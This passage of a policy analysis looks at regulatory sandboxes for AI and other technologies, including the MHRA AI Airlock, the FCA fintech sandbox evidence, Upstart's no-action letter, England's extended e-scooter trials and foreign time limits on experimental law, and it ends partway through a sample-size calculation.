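The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened its AI Airlock in 2024. Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* describes it as a sandbox for AI software that is itself a medical device. Firms work through a difficult regulatory question with the agency and other experts, and the device regulations still apply.

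The pilot included a handful of products. Software from Philips drafts the summary of a radiology report, and a tool from Lenus Health predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to become seriously ill. A product from AutoMedica answers clinicians' questions using national treatment guidelines.

The MHRA's 2025 reports on the pilot concentrate on three problems. The first is how to show that a product that writes text will rarely invent or omit something important. Checking a yes-or-no diagnosis against the right answer is fairly simple, but two good summaries of the same scan can use different words, so somebody has to decide what counts as an error. The second is how to explain a prediction to a doctor in a way that helps her spot a bad one. The third is how to detect a drop in a product's performance after hospitals start using it.

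All three are gaps in knowledge about how to meet a safety duty, and lifting the duty would not fill them. If a maker of summary software were excused from proving its accuracy, neither the maker nor the hospital would know any more about its errors. The reports are useful to other firms because they help fill these gaps. But they are about methods and give little evidence that the Airlock has made patients safer or brought products to market sooner. The MHRA thought the results good enough to choose seven more products for a second round in October 2025, including software that takes notes during consultations.

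Medical device law also has its own route for trials. In a clinical investigation, a firm can test on patients a device that lacks the usual approval if it notifies the MHRA at least 60 days beforehand and the agency does not object. The hospital also needs approval from an ethics committee. Firms have used this route for years without a minister having to suspend any rules for each trial. A safety law that lets people test new products under fixed conditions, as device law and Article 60 both do, may not need a separate power to waive it.

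### When advice is not enough

Advice from a regulator cannot lift a ban, whether on pavement robots or on software that reads X-rays without a radiologist. The Airlock can therefore help with products that assist radiologists but not with products that replace them.

Lawmakers can also allow trials by changing the law instead of waiving it. Estonia's parliament changed its traffic law in 2017 to allow delivery robots on pavements. This gave firms a legal basis for using the robots and pedestrians a rule that applied to every operator. The disadvantage is that parliament had to act before it had much evidence from the country's own streets.

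Surveys rarely ask whether a barrier to adopting AI is a legal ban, so it is hard to say how many are. The Office for National Statistics, in *Management practices and the adoption of technology and artificial intelligence in UK firms* (2025), found that the most common obstacle was difficulty in finding a use for AI, mentioned by 39 per cent of firms, followed by cost (21 per cent) and a lack of skills (16 per cent). In Eurostat's surveys of firms that considered AI but did not adopt it, a lack of expertise ranks first, and uncertainty about the legal consequences also ranks high.

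These surveys mostly cover businesses that might use AI, so they provide less evidence about the companies that develop it, which are more likely to run into a legal ban. Examples from ministers and officials provide some of the missing evidence.

| What stands in the way | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A ban, or a duty that only a person can perform | Pavement robots, X-rays read by software alone, ships without a crew | A new law or a waiver |
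| Doubt about what the rules mean | A conveyancer using AI to check documents | Joint advice, published guidance |
| A clear duty that is hard or expensive to meet | Proving that software summarises scans accurately | Shared testing methods, free help for small firms |
| No use for AI, or nobody who understands it | Many ordinary businesses | Training, which no sandbox replaces |

Only a few of the uses that ministers have advertised clearly belong in the first row. Investment advice from a model whose outputs cannot be explained probably belongs there too, although a better model could one day meet the duty to explain. Planning does not, because DSIT identified no law that the Lab would have to suspend. Ministers presumably chose their examples to show why they need the power, so firms in general probably face bans less often than in these examples.

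Bans still matter. A company can pay for advice or hire someone with the right skills, but it cannot pay for an exemption from section 72. Bans also tend to affect products that replace a professional entirely, where both the possible savings and the risks are largest. A few waivers could therefore greatly affect the economy and the people whose protection they remove.

The Bill could require firms to try advice first. The first condition in the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 already stops ministers from changing the law when guidance or some other means would be enough. A similar condition for sandboxes would make ministers explain, before each waiver, why an advisory Lab could not solve the problem. A firm whose product the law actually prohibits would easily meet this condition, perhaps with a one-page letter from its regulator. Other firms would get the help they needed without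 anyone losing a protection.

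## What do studies of fintech sandboxes show?

Regulators have run sandboxes in finance for longer than in any other industry, so most evidence about sandboxes comes from there. According to the researcher Ryan Nabil, sandboxes for financial technology (fintech) are still the most common type in the United States, although interest is shifting towards AI.

In its call for evidence, DSIT wrote that sandboxes can get products to market 40 per cent faster, and that firms in the AI Growth Lab could expect 6.6 times more investment than they would without it. Both figures come from the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, which has never suspended an Act of Parliament, and DSIT misstates what each one measures.

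### What the FCA can relax

The FCA took its first sandbox applications in June 2016. *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022) describes how firms test a product on real customers. At first the FCA admitted two groups a year and gave each six months, but since August 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time.

A start-up's first obstacle is usually the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which makes it a crime to carry on regulated business, such as selling insurance, without authorisation. The FCA cannot lift that ban, but it can authorise a firm for the test alone and limit, for example, how many customers it takes. According to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), an evaluation of its own innovation services, such a firm must meet the same minimum conditions as any other applicant, but officials judge it in proportion to the small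 amount of business it will do. By 2019, 41 firms had received a restricted authorisation of this kind or a change to an existing one.

Laka, a bicycle insurer, was one of the firms that tested this way. Its customers pay at the end of each month, and the price depends on the claims the firm has settled. Nobody could know the bill in advance, so Laka agreed to cap it. The firm later received full authorisation.

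The FCA can also tell a firm how it interprets the rules, often through an "informal steer". The firm relies on a steer at its own risk, and the FCA can still take enforcement action against the firm.

The FCA can give a firm stronger help by waiving or modifying one of its own rules for that firm. Section 138A of the 2000 Act allows this only if complying with the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver would not get in the way of the FCA's objectives, which include protecting consumers. If a minister had to meet both conditions before lifting the radiation rules, they would have to prove much more than that the rules hinder AI.

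If neither guidance nor a waiver is suitable, the FCA can issue a no-action letter, promising not to discipline the firm while it keeps to the agreed test. Customers can still sue.

None of this changes an Act of Parliament. The newer Digital Securities Sandbox can modify Acts, but it has not run long enough to produce results.

### Forty per cent faster

DSIT took the 40 per cent figure from the OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The OECD wrote that the sandbox had raised firms' average speed to market by 40 per cent compared with the FCA's standard authorisation time, and cited a 2021 academic article. The business magazine *Raconteur* has printed almost the same sentence.

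The 40 per cent figure comes from the FCA's evaluation, which measured how long officials took to decide on applications for authorisation. The average insurance intermediary and the average payments firm in the sandbox each got a decision in about 40 per cent less time than usual. The FCA warned that its samples were small and that many sandbox firms were not comparable to ordinary applicants. The figure also left out the weeks of help that these firms received before they applied. The confusion between faster decisions and faster market entry started at the FCA, because the foreword to the same document presents the 40 per cent as proof that firms are "getting to market quicker".

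A faster decision may not bring a product to market much sooner. Suppose a decision normally takes 200 days and a sandbox firm gets one in 120. If officials first spent eight weeks helping the firm prepare, the saving falls from 80 days to 24. Ordinary applicants also have to prepare, so the true saving is probably somewhere in between. For a product that took two years to build, either saving is a small part of the total wait.

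The FCA had a separate service for new asset managers, which cut the average decision time from 199 days to 102. The FCA attributed this to the staff time that it and the firms spent. If staff time also explains the sandbox result, ministers could get much of the benefit by paying for more caseworkers.

### Investment 6.6 times higher

The OECD credited the 6.6 figure to Goo and Heo (2020), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry*, but they only cite it in their review of earlier work. They describe it as the rise in average investment in firms after the firms left the UK sandbox, and do not explain the calculation.

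The figure therefore compares firms with their own past. Start-ups that survive usually raise more money in each round. One that raised £500,000 in its first year and £3.3 million two years later would show a 6.6-fold increase, and might have done so without talking to a regulator. DSIT nevertheless presented the number as the difference the Lab would make.

A few large deals can also dominate an average. The FCA reported that six of the 15 start-ups in its first group later raised more than £135 million between them. That is 40 per cent of the group, which is separate from the figure for speed. The OECD also says that 40 per cent of firms in the first group later received funding, but it then introduces the 6.6 figure with "Put differently", as if the two expressed the same fact. Goo and Heo put the share at 30 per cent.

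### Do these figures support suspending Acts?

DSIT cited the FCA's results as evidence that "sandboxes which make statutory modifications can deliver exceptional economic returns", although the FCA's sandbox makes no statutory modifications. The OECD may have contributed to the mistake by defining a sandbox as an arrangement in which firms obtain a waiver from legal provisions or compliance processes, and then using the FCA as its main example. But DSIT had written in the previous paragraph that most UK sandboxes are advisory. It also mentioned, without giving a figure, that participants in a Singaporean innovation hub reported more investment.

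The evidence suggests that regulators can help firms a lot through restricted authorisations and advice. DSIT could fairly reply that a waiver might help a firm even more if its product is illegal, since the firm would go from no sales to some. The British studies can't test this, because the FCA could not have admitted a firm that needed relief from an Act. Investors might also value a temporary exemption less than an authorisation that the firm can hope to keep.

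The closest thing to direct evidence comes from South Korea, where a special Act of 2019 lets the financial regulator exempt chosen services from provisions in other financial Acts. The Korean study *Lessons from Financial Regulatory Sandbox on Financial Services Industry* reports that 36 start-ups raised on average more than twice as much after their selection as before it. Like the 6.6 figure, this is a before-and-after comparison, so it does not show that selection caused the increase. The study also suggests that consumers view the scheme favourably, but this does not show whether they were better off.

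### Why accepted firms look better

Comparing firms in a sandbox with firms outside it is better than comparing them with their own past, but the two groups may differ from the start because the regulator chooses which firms to admit. The FCA reported that 76 per cent of the firms that tested in its first group were still active in the UK about two years later, against 57 per cent of the applicants it had turned down. A regulator that chose its firms well would see a gap like this even if its sandbox did nothing for them.

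Suppose that 150 firms apply to a sandbox, 90 of them sound and 60 shaky. Over two years, four in five of the sound firms and two in five of the shaky ones survive, whether or not they enter the sandbox. The regulator accepts 50 firms and is fairly good at spotting the sound ones.

| | Sound firms | Shaky firms | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (50) | 45 | 5 | 36 + 2 = 38 | 76% |
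| Rejected (100) | 45 | 55 | 36 + 22 = 58 | 58% |

The gap is 18 percentage points, almost the same as the FCA's, and the sandbox caused none of it. Statisticians call this selection bias. The FCA says it does not choose firms for their commercial prospects, but it wants applicants who have studied the rules and have a well-developed plan for the test. Firms that organised are probably more likely to survive even without the sandbox.

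Firms that drop out early distort the results in the same direction. Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report* states that about 90 per cent of the firms that tested in the first group moved towards a wider launch. That figure excludes firms that dropped out before testing, and in the sandbox's first year only 41 of the 50 firms the FCA accepted reached testing.

The FCA's evaluation says that a causal link is very difficult to establish because nobody can know how each firm would have done without help.

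### The best estimate

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful attempt to deal with selection bias. It tracks the money that UK fintech firms raised each quarter from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019, a period in which the FCA admitted 118 firms in five groups.

The first comparison uses only firms that entered the sandbox. Firms that entered in 2018 were still outside when the first group entered in November 2016, so they show what might have happened to the first group without the sandbox. All the firms passed the FCA's selection, so they should be of similar quality. The second comparison matches sandbox firms with firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the sex of the chief executive.

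Both comparisons gave almost the same result. Entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm received over the next two years by about 15 per cent, or roughly $700,000. It also increased a firm's chance of raising any money by 50 per cent in relative terms, so if ten in 100 similar firms would otherwise find an investor in some period, 15 in 100 sandbox firms would.

These are real gains, but a 15 per cent increase is far less than 6.6 times. The study with the smaller estimate had been out for nearly five years when DSIT published its call for evidence.

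Cornelli and colleagues also looked at why investors put in more money. Smaller and younger firms gained the most, and the sandbox brought in more first-time and foreign investors, who tend to know least about a firm. Firms whose chief executives had a background in law gained less, presumably because they needed less help with the rules. They conclude that the sandbox works partly as a stamp of approval and partly by making regulation less uncertain. Both effects are possible without suspending an Act.

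The estimate may be biased because selection into the sandbox was not random, as the paper acknowledges, and matching firms by age and industry does not account for the founders' ability. Firms may also apply when they are about to seek funding. The paper found no difference in funding trends before entry, which makes this less likely, though private talks with investors would not appear in its data. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters and no longer statistically significant after four, so some of the money may have arrived earlier than it otherwise would have, rather than being additional.

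The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), reports the same two estimates and also finds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to patent inventions.

### Effects on a whole industry

A sandbox could help its participants at the expense of their rivals, or it could help firms that never take part. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the effect on the whole UK industry, including competition and the entry of new firms. They found positive externalities, or benefits for firms outside the sandbox. For example, if a start-up's test shows investors that a new kind of payment app is lawful, other developers of such apps may raise money more easily.

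If the sandbox also helped firms outside it, Cornelli and colleagues may have underestimated its benefit, because some of their comparison firms gained too. But firms are likely to apply from areas of finance that are already growing, so it is hard to tell whether the sandbox attracted the new entrants. More competition may lower prices, but the number of new firms does not show how they treat their customers.

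Goo and Heo compared nine countries that had opened sandboxes, including the UK, Singapore and Australia, with nine that had not. In the countries with sandboxes, total venture investment in fintech rose by an average of 37.7 per cent after the sandbox opened, and the average deal grew by 86.4 per cent. Both increases were significantly larger than in the countries without sandboxes.

This is weaker evidence than the British studies. The study uses data on many individual deals, but its regression compares only 18 countries. The comparison group includes the United States and China, which were already the largest fintech markets and so had less room for fast growth. Governments that open sandboxes also tend to be keen on fintech and to help it in other ways, and the regression controls only for financial market development and innovation.

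The number of deals did not go up. The study tested only for an increase, but its statistics suggest that the number fell in the sandbox countries, though the change was not clearly different from that in the other nine. More money went into fewer, larger investments, an odd result for a policy meant to help small firms get started.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the sandbox's more recent years. Producing one is harder now that the FCA no longer admits firms in groups, because the best comparison depended on those groups. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* still quotes the earlier figures of 15 and 50 per cent. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* reports that applications to the sandbox and a related advice service rose by 49 per cent in 2025, to 194, which suggests that firms value the help.

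### What nobody counted

The studies mostly measure how much money firms raise, whether they survive and whether they patent anything, and hardly cover effects on customers. Cornelli and colleagues say the sandbox was too new for them to assess its effects on consumers or financial stability. The FCA could not quantify any improvement in competition and relied on case studies.

One of those case studies does measure a benefit. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app with automatic savings rules, and customers who used the rules saved around 20 per cent more than similar customers outside the trial. Banks are more likely to publish a result like this than a count of customers who misunderstood the product. No study seems to have checked whether sandbox firms treated customers worse than other firms did.

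The UK already collects some of the information a researcher would need. The Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints that firms have failed to settle, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays some customers of failed firms, and the FCA publishes its enforcement decisions. The ombudsman names only firms with a fair number of complaints, so most start-ups would be missing from its published figures, but the FCA could ask for the unpublished ones. In 2019 the FCA promised to collect more information from the firms it supported and follow them for longer.

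Harry Armstrong of the innovation foundation Nesta told Raconteur that there was "very little robust evidence" on such programmes anywhere. Cornelli's work has since improved the evidence about funding, but not about whether people came to harm, which is the most important question for a power to waive safety law. Even a perfect record in finance would not settle that question, because a customer in a financial test usually risks a limited sum that the firm can pay back.

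### Riskwashing

The political economists Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska argue that the FCA's sandbox is a form of "riskwashing". In their view, it makes new financial products look safer than they are, because the public sees that a respected regulator has let them through. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is.

The funding studies support part of this argument. Most of the extra investment arrived within two quarters of entry, when a six-month test had barely finished, so investors were responding to a firm's admission rather than its results. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* also says taking part gives "a degree of reassurance to investors". Customers who see a firm on the FCA's list might be similarly reassured, although the list shows only that the firm is testing or has tested.

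The FCA's supporters would reply that the reassurance is deserved. By 2024 the FCA had approved only 195 firms from more than 630 applications, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2024). Those firms accept limits, report regularly and must have a way to compensate customers, which is more supervision than most small firms receive. On this view, investors have good reason to trust the FCA's choice, as the better survival of sandbox firms suggests.

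This is a good answer for investors but a weaker one for customers, because a firm can survive by treating its customers badly. Brown and Piroska interpret what the sandbox is for, but they do not show that it led anyone to buy a harmful product. Comparing complaints and losses between sandbox firms and similar firms outside could settle the question.

The risk of riskwashing might be greater in the AI Growth Lab. The FCA checks sandbox firms against rules that still apply, whereas a statutory sandbox would admit a product because it breaks a rule. Patients might well think "government-approved trial" means the software has passed the normal tests, when its developer applied for the trial to avoid one of them.

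### Counting complaints in Utah

Utah's sandbox for legal services shows that a regulator can publish figures on harm. The Utah Supreme Court opened it in 2020 to allow, under supervision, companies with non-lawyer owners and services in which software or people without a law licence give legal help. Courts usually decide who may practise law in American states, so the court was waiving its own rules, as the FCA does.

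The office that runs the sandbox looks for three kinds of harm: a client gets a wrong or unsuitable legal result, fails to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buys a service they did not need. Participants report regularly on the services they provide, and the office publishes the number of complaints about harm alongside the number of services. There has been about one complaint for every several thousand services.

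The sandbox's rate of one complaint per several thousand services is reassuring, but complaints are a poor measure of bad legal help. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has no defence against eviction, she may move out without ever learning of the mistake, and so never complain. A company that produces thousands of simple documents also lowers the rate for the whole sandbox, which could hide a bad record in a small but risky service. Ordinary lawyers do not report how many services they provide, so nobody can compare their complaint rate with the sandbox's.

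The office could solve some of these problems by having experienced lawyers check a random sample of files and by publishing a separate rate for each type of service. British ministers could require both from the start of any trial.

### Upstart's no-action letter

In September 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave its first no-action letter to Upstart, an online lender. Upstart's AI model uses an applicant's education and work history as well as the usual credit record. Such a model might break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, if, for instance, it gave worse results to Black applicants. The Bureau's staff wrote that they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under the Act. The Act still applied, and customers could still sue.

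In return, Upstart had to send the Bureau information about its lending. In 2019 the Bureau published results from the company's own tests. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model and charged interest rates 16 per cent lower on average. Approvals rose in every racial and ethnic group tested. Regulators rarely get such detailed evidence about an AI product, and the Bureau got it without any law being suspended.

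In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart quoted a higher loan price to a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and a civil rights organisation to appoint an independent monitor, which reported in 2021 that Upstart's lending model approved Black applicants markedly less often than white ones.

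Both sets of results can be true. If a traditional model approves 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants, and a new model approves 63 and 38, approvals rise by about a quarter in each group, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 25 per 100 applicants. The Bureau's comparison would show an improvement for both groups, and the monitor's would show a serious disparity. Whoever writes the conditions for a trial has to decide in advance which comparison will count.

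The Bureau gave Upstart a new three-year letter in November 2020 but ended it in June 2022 at the company's request, because Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model without waiting for the Bureau to review them. Upstart's duty to report under the letter ended too. A licence that prohibits unapproved updates, as one for X-ray software might, would frustrate AI firms in the same way. But Upstart could give up the letter and carry on lending, because its business had never depended on the letter. A firm in a statutory sandbox could not leave so easily, since its product would become illegal again, so it would probably press officials to relax the condition instead.

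## What happens when a trial is due to end?

If a delivery robot is legal only during a trial, three things could happen when the trial is due to end. The old law could apply again and ban the robot from the pavement. Ministers could extend the exemption, and the robot would keep operating under its licence. Or ministers could make the change permanent, which would let every firm that meets the new rule use the pavement.

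Under the law, an exemption with an end date expires unless somebody acts. Expiry is the only outcome that immediately hurts people a minister can name, such as the firm's staff and customers. An extension postpones those losses and rarely causes a row, so ministers are likely to choose it even if they have learned little from the trial.

### The cliff edge

DSIT reasonably fears a "cliff-edge" at the end of a successful trial. A trial might last 18 months, but a new Act can take years, and the firm might run out of money in between. Investors can foresee this, so if trials cannot lead to permanent changes in the law, the firms that apply may mostly be big ones that can afford to shut a product down.

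The threat of closure gives a firm a reason to collect good evidence. A firm that expects to continue whatever the results can treat the evaluation as a formality. The end date also becomes harder to enforce over time, because the firm gains customers and staff and can say that it invested only because the government let it. The firm also knows the product better than anyone else and usually holds most of the data.

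Some of this pressure is avoidable. British courts sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise, so each licence should state that it promises nothing after its end date. Ministers could also allow a short winding-down period in which the firm keeps serving existing customers but takes no new ones. This would make the ending less abrupt without changing the law for everybody.

### England's e-scooter trials

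The best British example of a trial that nobody ended involves rental e-scooters, which ministers allowed in chosen areas of England in July 2020. The law treats e-scooters as motor vehicles, and private ones remain illegal on public roads.

Ministers allowed the rental e-scooter trials without a power to suspend Acts. The Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) explains that ministers amended regulations on driving licences, motorcycle helmets, vehicle registration and cycle lanes, and issued special vehicle orders to operators they considered suitable. Riders still need a driving licence and insurance cover, because Acts of Parliament require both. An Act also defines cycle tracks, so ministers couldn't change the definition, and councils that wanted scooters on their cycle tracks had to redesignate the tracks as cycle lanes.

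The trials were supposed to end in November 2021. Governments of both main parties have since extended them, five times in all.

| New end date | The department's reason |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The trials had started slowly in the pandemic and needed time to gather evidence |
| November 2022 | It had issued new guidance to strengthen safety measures |
| 31 May 2024 | It wanted to reflect on what further evidence it might need |
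| May 2026 | It wanted to build on what it had learned and study how travel was changing after the pandemic |
| May 2028 | It still had "evidence gaps", including on safety |

A trial planned for 16 months will therefore have lasted nearly eight years. The evaluations repeatedly came too late to inform the decisions they were meant for. Researchers on the first evaluation were still collecting data in December 2021, a month after the trial's original end date. The government published their report on 15 December 2022, after the second extension had ended and the third had begun. The Department for Transport's *Second national evaluation of the e-scooter trials* (2025) is a plan for more research, particularly on safety and on which kinds of transport the scooters replace. It came out two months after the government announced the fifth extension.

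The Department for Transport also let new areas join the e-scooter trials. According to its *Request a new e-scooter trial*, the first applications opened on 21 July 2025 and a second round would follow in early 2026. Bodyshop Magazine's *Electric scooter trials extended until 2028* reports that new areas had to offer insights that the existing trials could not. By then only 18 trials were running, down from the 32 that had started.

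The road safety charity IAM RoadSmart accused the government of "kicking the can down the road" by extending the trials, and Thorpe (2025), in *England extends e-scooter trials but operators face continued uncertainty*, describes firms that cannot plan beyond the next deadline. An abrupt end would be worse for the operators. Musa (2026), in *London's e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending*, notes that an expired trial would force them out of the country. Riders would also lose a service that Londoners used for more than 340,000 rental trips in July 2026, the most in any month so far. The city has contracts with two operators, Voi and Lime, until the current end date. The government still promises only to legislate "when Parliamentary time allows".

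Both sides of the argument about permanence can cite the e-scooter trials. Chris Carr uses them as proof that Parliament is too slow, and ministers with a power to make trial changes permanent might have settled the matter years ago. But the department's reasons for extending the trials were mostly about missing evidence, and a faster way to change the law would not have produced any. That power might even have let ministers legalise the scooters before anybody had a reliable idea of how dangerous they were.

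### What the scooters showed about safety

The Department for Transport hired the engineering consultancy Arup and the research agency NatCen to carry out the first evaluation, using data on 14.5 million trips up to the end of 2021. The *National evaluation of e-scooter trials* (2022) estimated 13 casualties per million miles on rental e-scooters, against 3.9 on pedal cycles. Casualties include anyone killed or injured in a collision that the police recorded. Two people had died in the trials.

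The report calls the estimate provisional and advises caution. *What have we learnt from the e-scooter trials*, by PACTS, a council that advises Parliament on transport safety, reports 129 casualties from six of the 30 trial areas. With that many casualties, chance could move the rate by about a sixth in either direction, which is far too little to explain a threefold gap. But two deaths are too few to show whether rental scooters killed more people per mile than bicycles did, because a trial where two deaths are expected on average will often have none and sometimes have five.

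The larger doubt is that police records miss many minor injuries and falls in which nobody else is involved, for cyclists as well as scooter riders. In the evaluation's survey, 82 per cent of the riders who had been in a collision said no other vehicle or pedestrian was involved. A Liverpool hospital study found similar rates of bone and muscle injuries on rental scooters and bicycles. It counted only certain injuries at one trauma centre, so it doesn't refute the police figures, but it is a reason to suspect that the true gap is smaller.

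Inexperience probably explains part of the gap. Of people who had rented a scooter only once, 4.2 per cent reported a collision on that trip, compared with 1.4 per cent on the latest trip of those who had rented one more than 20 times. The Department for Transport's *Government response to the e-scooter trials evaluation report* (2022) accepted that collisions were more frequent than on pedal cycles but attributed this partly to the novelty of scooters. This is only limited reassurance for a minister considering legalisation, which would put a lot of new riders on the road at once.

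The injury count for London's e-scooter trial depends on the source. TfL's *London e-scooter trial safety factsheet phase 1*, which uses police data, reports that private e-scooters were involved in six rider deaths, 168 serious injuries to riders or passengers and 68 serious injuries to pedestrians during the first phase. Trial scooters accounted for 6 per cent of all deaths and serious injuries involving e-scooters, or about 15 people. But the Greater London Authority's *London rental e-scooter trial* gives 29 serious injuries and no deaths for the trial. The second figure most likely includes injuries that riders reported to the operators and not to the police. If so, a minister's comparison with another form of transport could be out by a factor of two, depending on which count is used.

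The trial also covered a safer product than the one people most want to buy. London's rental scooters have a top speed of 12.5mph, large wheels and lights that stay on. They must by law be insured, and the operators can ban bad riders. The evaluation cites an estimate that 750,000 private e-scooters, of widely varying design, may be in use in the UK. *Reported road casualties Great Britain*, the official statistics for 2024, gives no casualty rate for e-scooters because the statisticians had no robust data on trips or mileage. The Independent's *Ten riders killed in e-scooter collisions in Great Britain last year* (2026) reports an estimated 1,484 casualties in 2025 in collisions involving e-scooters of any kind. So after more than six years of trials, ministers know a fair amount about supervised rental scooters and much less about the private ones that a general change in the law would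 cover.

The trials produced some useful changes. Every rental scooter now carries an identification number so that pedestrians can report bad riders, and the Department for Transport has pushed operators harder to provide helmets. But the published monitoring data, which the department's *Rental e-scooter trials monitoring data, January 2022 to May 2024* describes, cover trips, availability, use, duration and distance, and do not include injuries.

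### Permits that outlive the trial in South Korea

South Korea faced the problem of expiring trials early. Its sandbox laws date from 2019 and typically gave a trial two years, with one extension of two more, after which the firm had to stop. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport's *Expected to expand the smart city regulatory sandbox nationwide* (2021) says that, under its own scheme, projects had to close when the period ended even if nobody had updated the regulations. As the first trials approached that point, the government amended one sandbox law after another so that firms could continue.

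The Industrial Convergence Promotion Act is the clearest example. Joo's *The 'Demonstration Special Case Project' with Proven Safety Transitions to 'Temporary Approval'* describes the procedure, which took effect on 16 September 2021. A firm can ask for a change in the law up to two months before its exemption expires. The ministry responsible for the rule then reviews the trial results and reports to a committee. If the trial has proved the product safe and the law needs changing, the ministry must start work on the change immediately. The exemption can then become a temporary permit, which renews automatically until the new rule is ready. Kwon's *'Regulatory Sandbox' Temporary Approval Introduced... Preventing Business Suspension Even After Expiration* adds that an exemption counts as unexpired while officials are deciding.

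The law on information technology contains an exception. Under an amendment reported by Cha in *Increased Effectiveness of ICT Regulatory Sandbox... Mandatory Regulatory Reforms Within 4 Years*, regulators must revise the rules behind a temporary permit within four years, and the permit continues if they are unavoidably late. It does not continue if the rule that needs changing is in an Act, which the National Assembly would have to amend. Cha reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Enhances Effectiveness of ICT Regulatory Sandbox* that a later amendment let ordinary trial exemptions turn into permits too, except where a law explicitly prohibits the activity.

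Finance has a firmer limit. The financial regulator can exempt firms from Acts, and the FSC's *Government Approves Revised Law to Support Innovative Financial Services* (2021) explains that an exemption can continue for up to 18 more months once the authorities have agreed to change the rule. If they have not changed it by then, the firm has to stop.

The Korean system is better than the English one because it extends a trial when the evidence is good but lawmakers have not yet changed the law. England's scooter trials got most of their extensions because the evidence was not good enough, which is a reason to fix a trial or end it. The Korean system also requires officials to respond when a firm asks for a decision.

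The weakness of South Korea's system is that, outside finance, a temporary permit may have no real end. A firm with a permit can sell its product while rivals without one cannot, so it may be in no hurry for a new law that lets them in. The regulator is also under less pressure, because no business will close if the new law is late. Smart City Korea's *What has changed in our daily life in the regulatory sandbox* counts 129 changes to regulations in the first three years, from more than 600 exemptions. That is about one in five, although many of the trials were probably still running then.

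Firms that depend on exemptions also have an interest in lighter conditions. In June 2026 the South Korean government moved to stop officials from attaching excessive conditions unrelated to a company's core business in regulation-free zones, which are areas set aside for trials (Boo, 2026, *South Korea clarifies conditions on regulatory sandbox exemptions*). Removing pointless conditions is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which ones are unrelated, and a condition that protects passers-by could easily look unrelated to a firm whose customers are other people.

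### How long is too long?

Since 2003, Article 37-1 of the French constitution has allowed laws and regulations to contain experimental provisions "for a limited purpose and duration", but it does not specify a number of years. Article 72 lets local authorities depart from national law as an experiment, also for a limited purpose and time, unless this would affect the essential conditions for exercising a public freedom or a constitutional right.

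A 2003 law on the constitutional rules sets time limits for these local experiments. An experiment can last up to five years. Before it ends, parliament must decide whether to prolong it for up to three more years, make it general or abandon it. If parliament does nothing, the experiment stops. However, it can continue for up to a year past its end date if somebody has introduced a bill to settle its future. This avoids an abrupt stop without letting the experiment continue indefinitely.

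French rules limit how long an experiment can last, but they don't stop politicians from acting before the results are in. In 2007 France began testing the *revenu de solidarité active*, an income top-up for people in low-paid work, in some of its *départements*. The test was planned to run for up to three years. Parliament extended the benefit to the whole country in December 2008, months before the evaluators finished their final report.

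In Australia, the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation expects regulations that exempt people from an Act, or modify how it applies to them, to end within about three years. If the government still wants the exemption then, it should amend the Act or make new regulations and explain why it needs them. This limit is not legally binding, but either House can strike down most such regulations, and the committee can start that process. A minister can keep an exemption going by remaking it every three years, but Parliament gets another chance to object each time. Under the same system, Parliament would have had two such chances by now with England's e-scooters.

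Both limits are much shorter than the ten years Senator Cruz's bill would allow. How long a trial should last depends on how long it takes to find out what the minister needs to know, so a single maximum will be too long for some products and too short for others. It could still serve as an outer limit, with a shorter period set for each trial.

*Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), by the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, examines two kinds of temporary law. A sunset clause ends a law on a certain date. An experimental law departs from the normal rules for a limited group, place and time, and the legislature evaluates it before deciding whether to apply it to everybody. Ranchordás thinks lawmakers should use both more often, especially for new technology, where they must act before they know much. In *Experimental Regulations for AI* (2021), she writes that the methods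 and ethics of sandboxes have not been studied enough.

An end date alone doesn't make a trial an experiment. The English schools power had an end date but no published evaluation, and Parliament deleted the date. The e-scooter trials had both, but the evaluations came after the end dates. The Regulating for Growth Bill could require the evaluation to be published some months before a trial's end date, and refuse an extension if it isn't.

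### Why a small trial can look safe

Suppose that radiologists miss something important in 1 per cent of chest X-rays, and that the software in a trial does so in 1.5 per cent. In a hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, the software would miss something important in 500 more of them than the radiologists would. A trial has to be surprisingly large to detect a difference of this size.

The standard calculation starts with two choices. A 5 per cent significance level means that, if the software were really as good as the radiologists, the trial would wrongly report a difference only one time in 20. A power of 80 per cent means that, if the software really were worse by the stated amount, the trial would detect it four times out of five. For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is roughly

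n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

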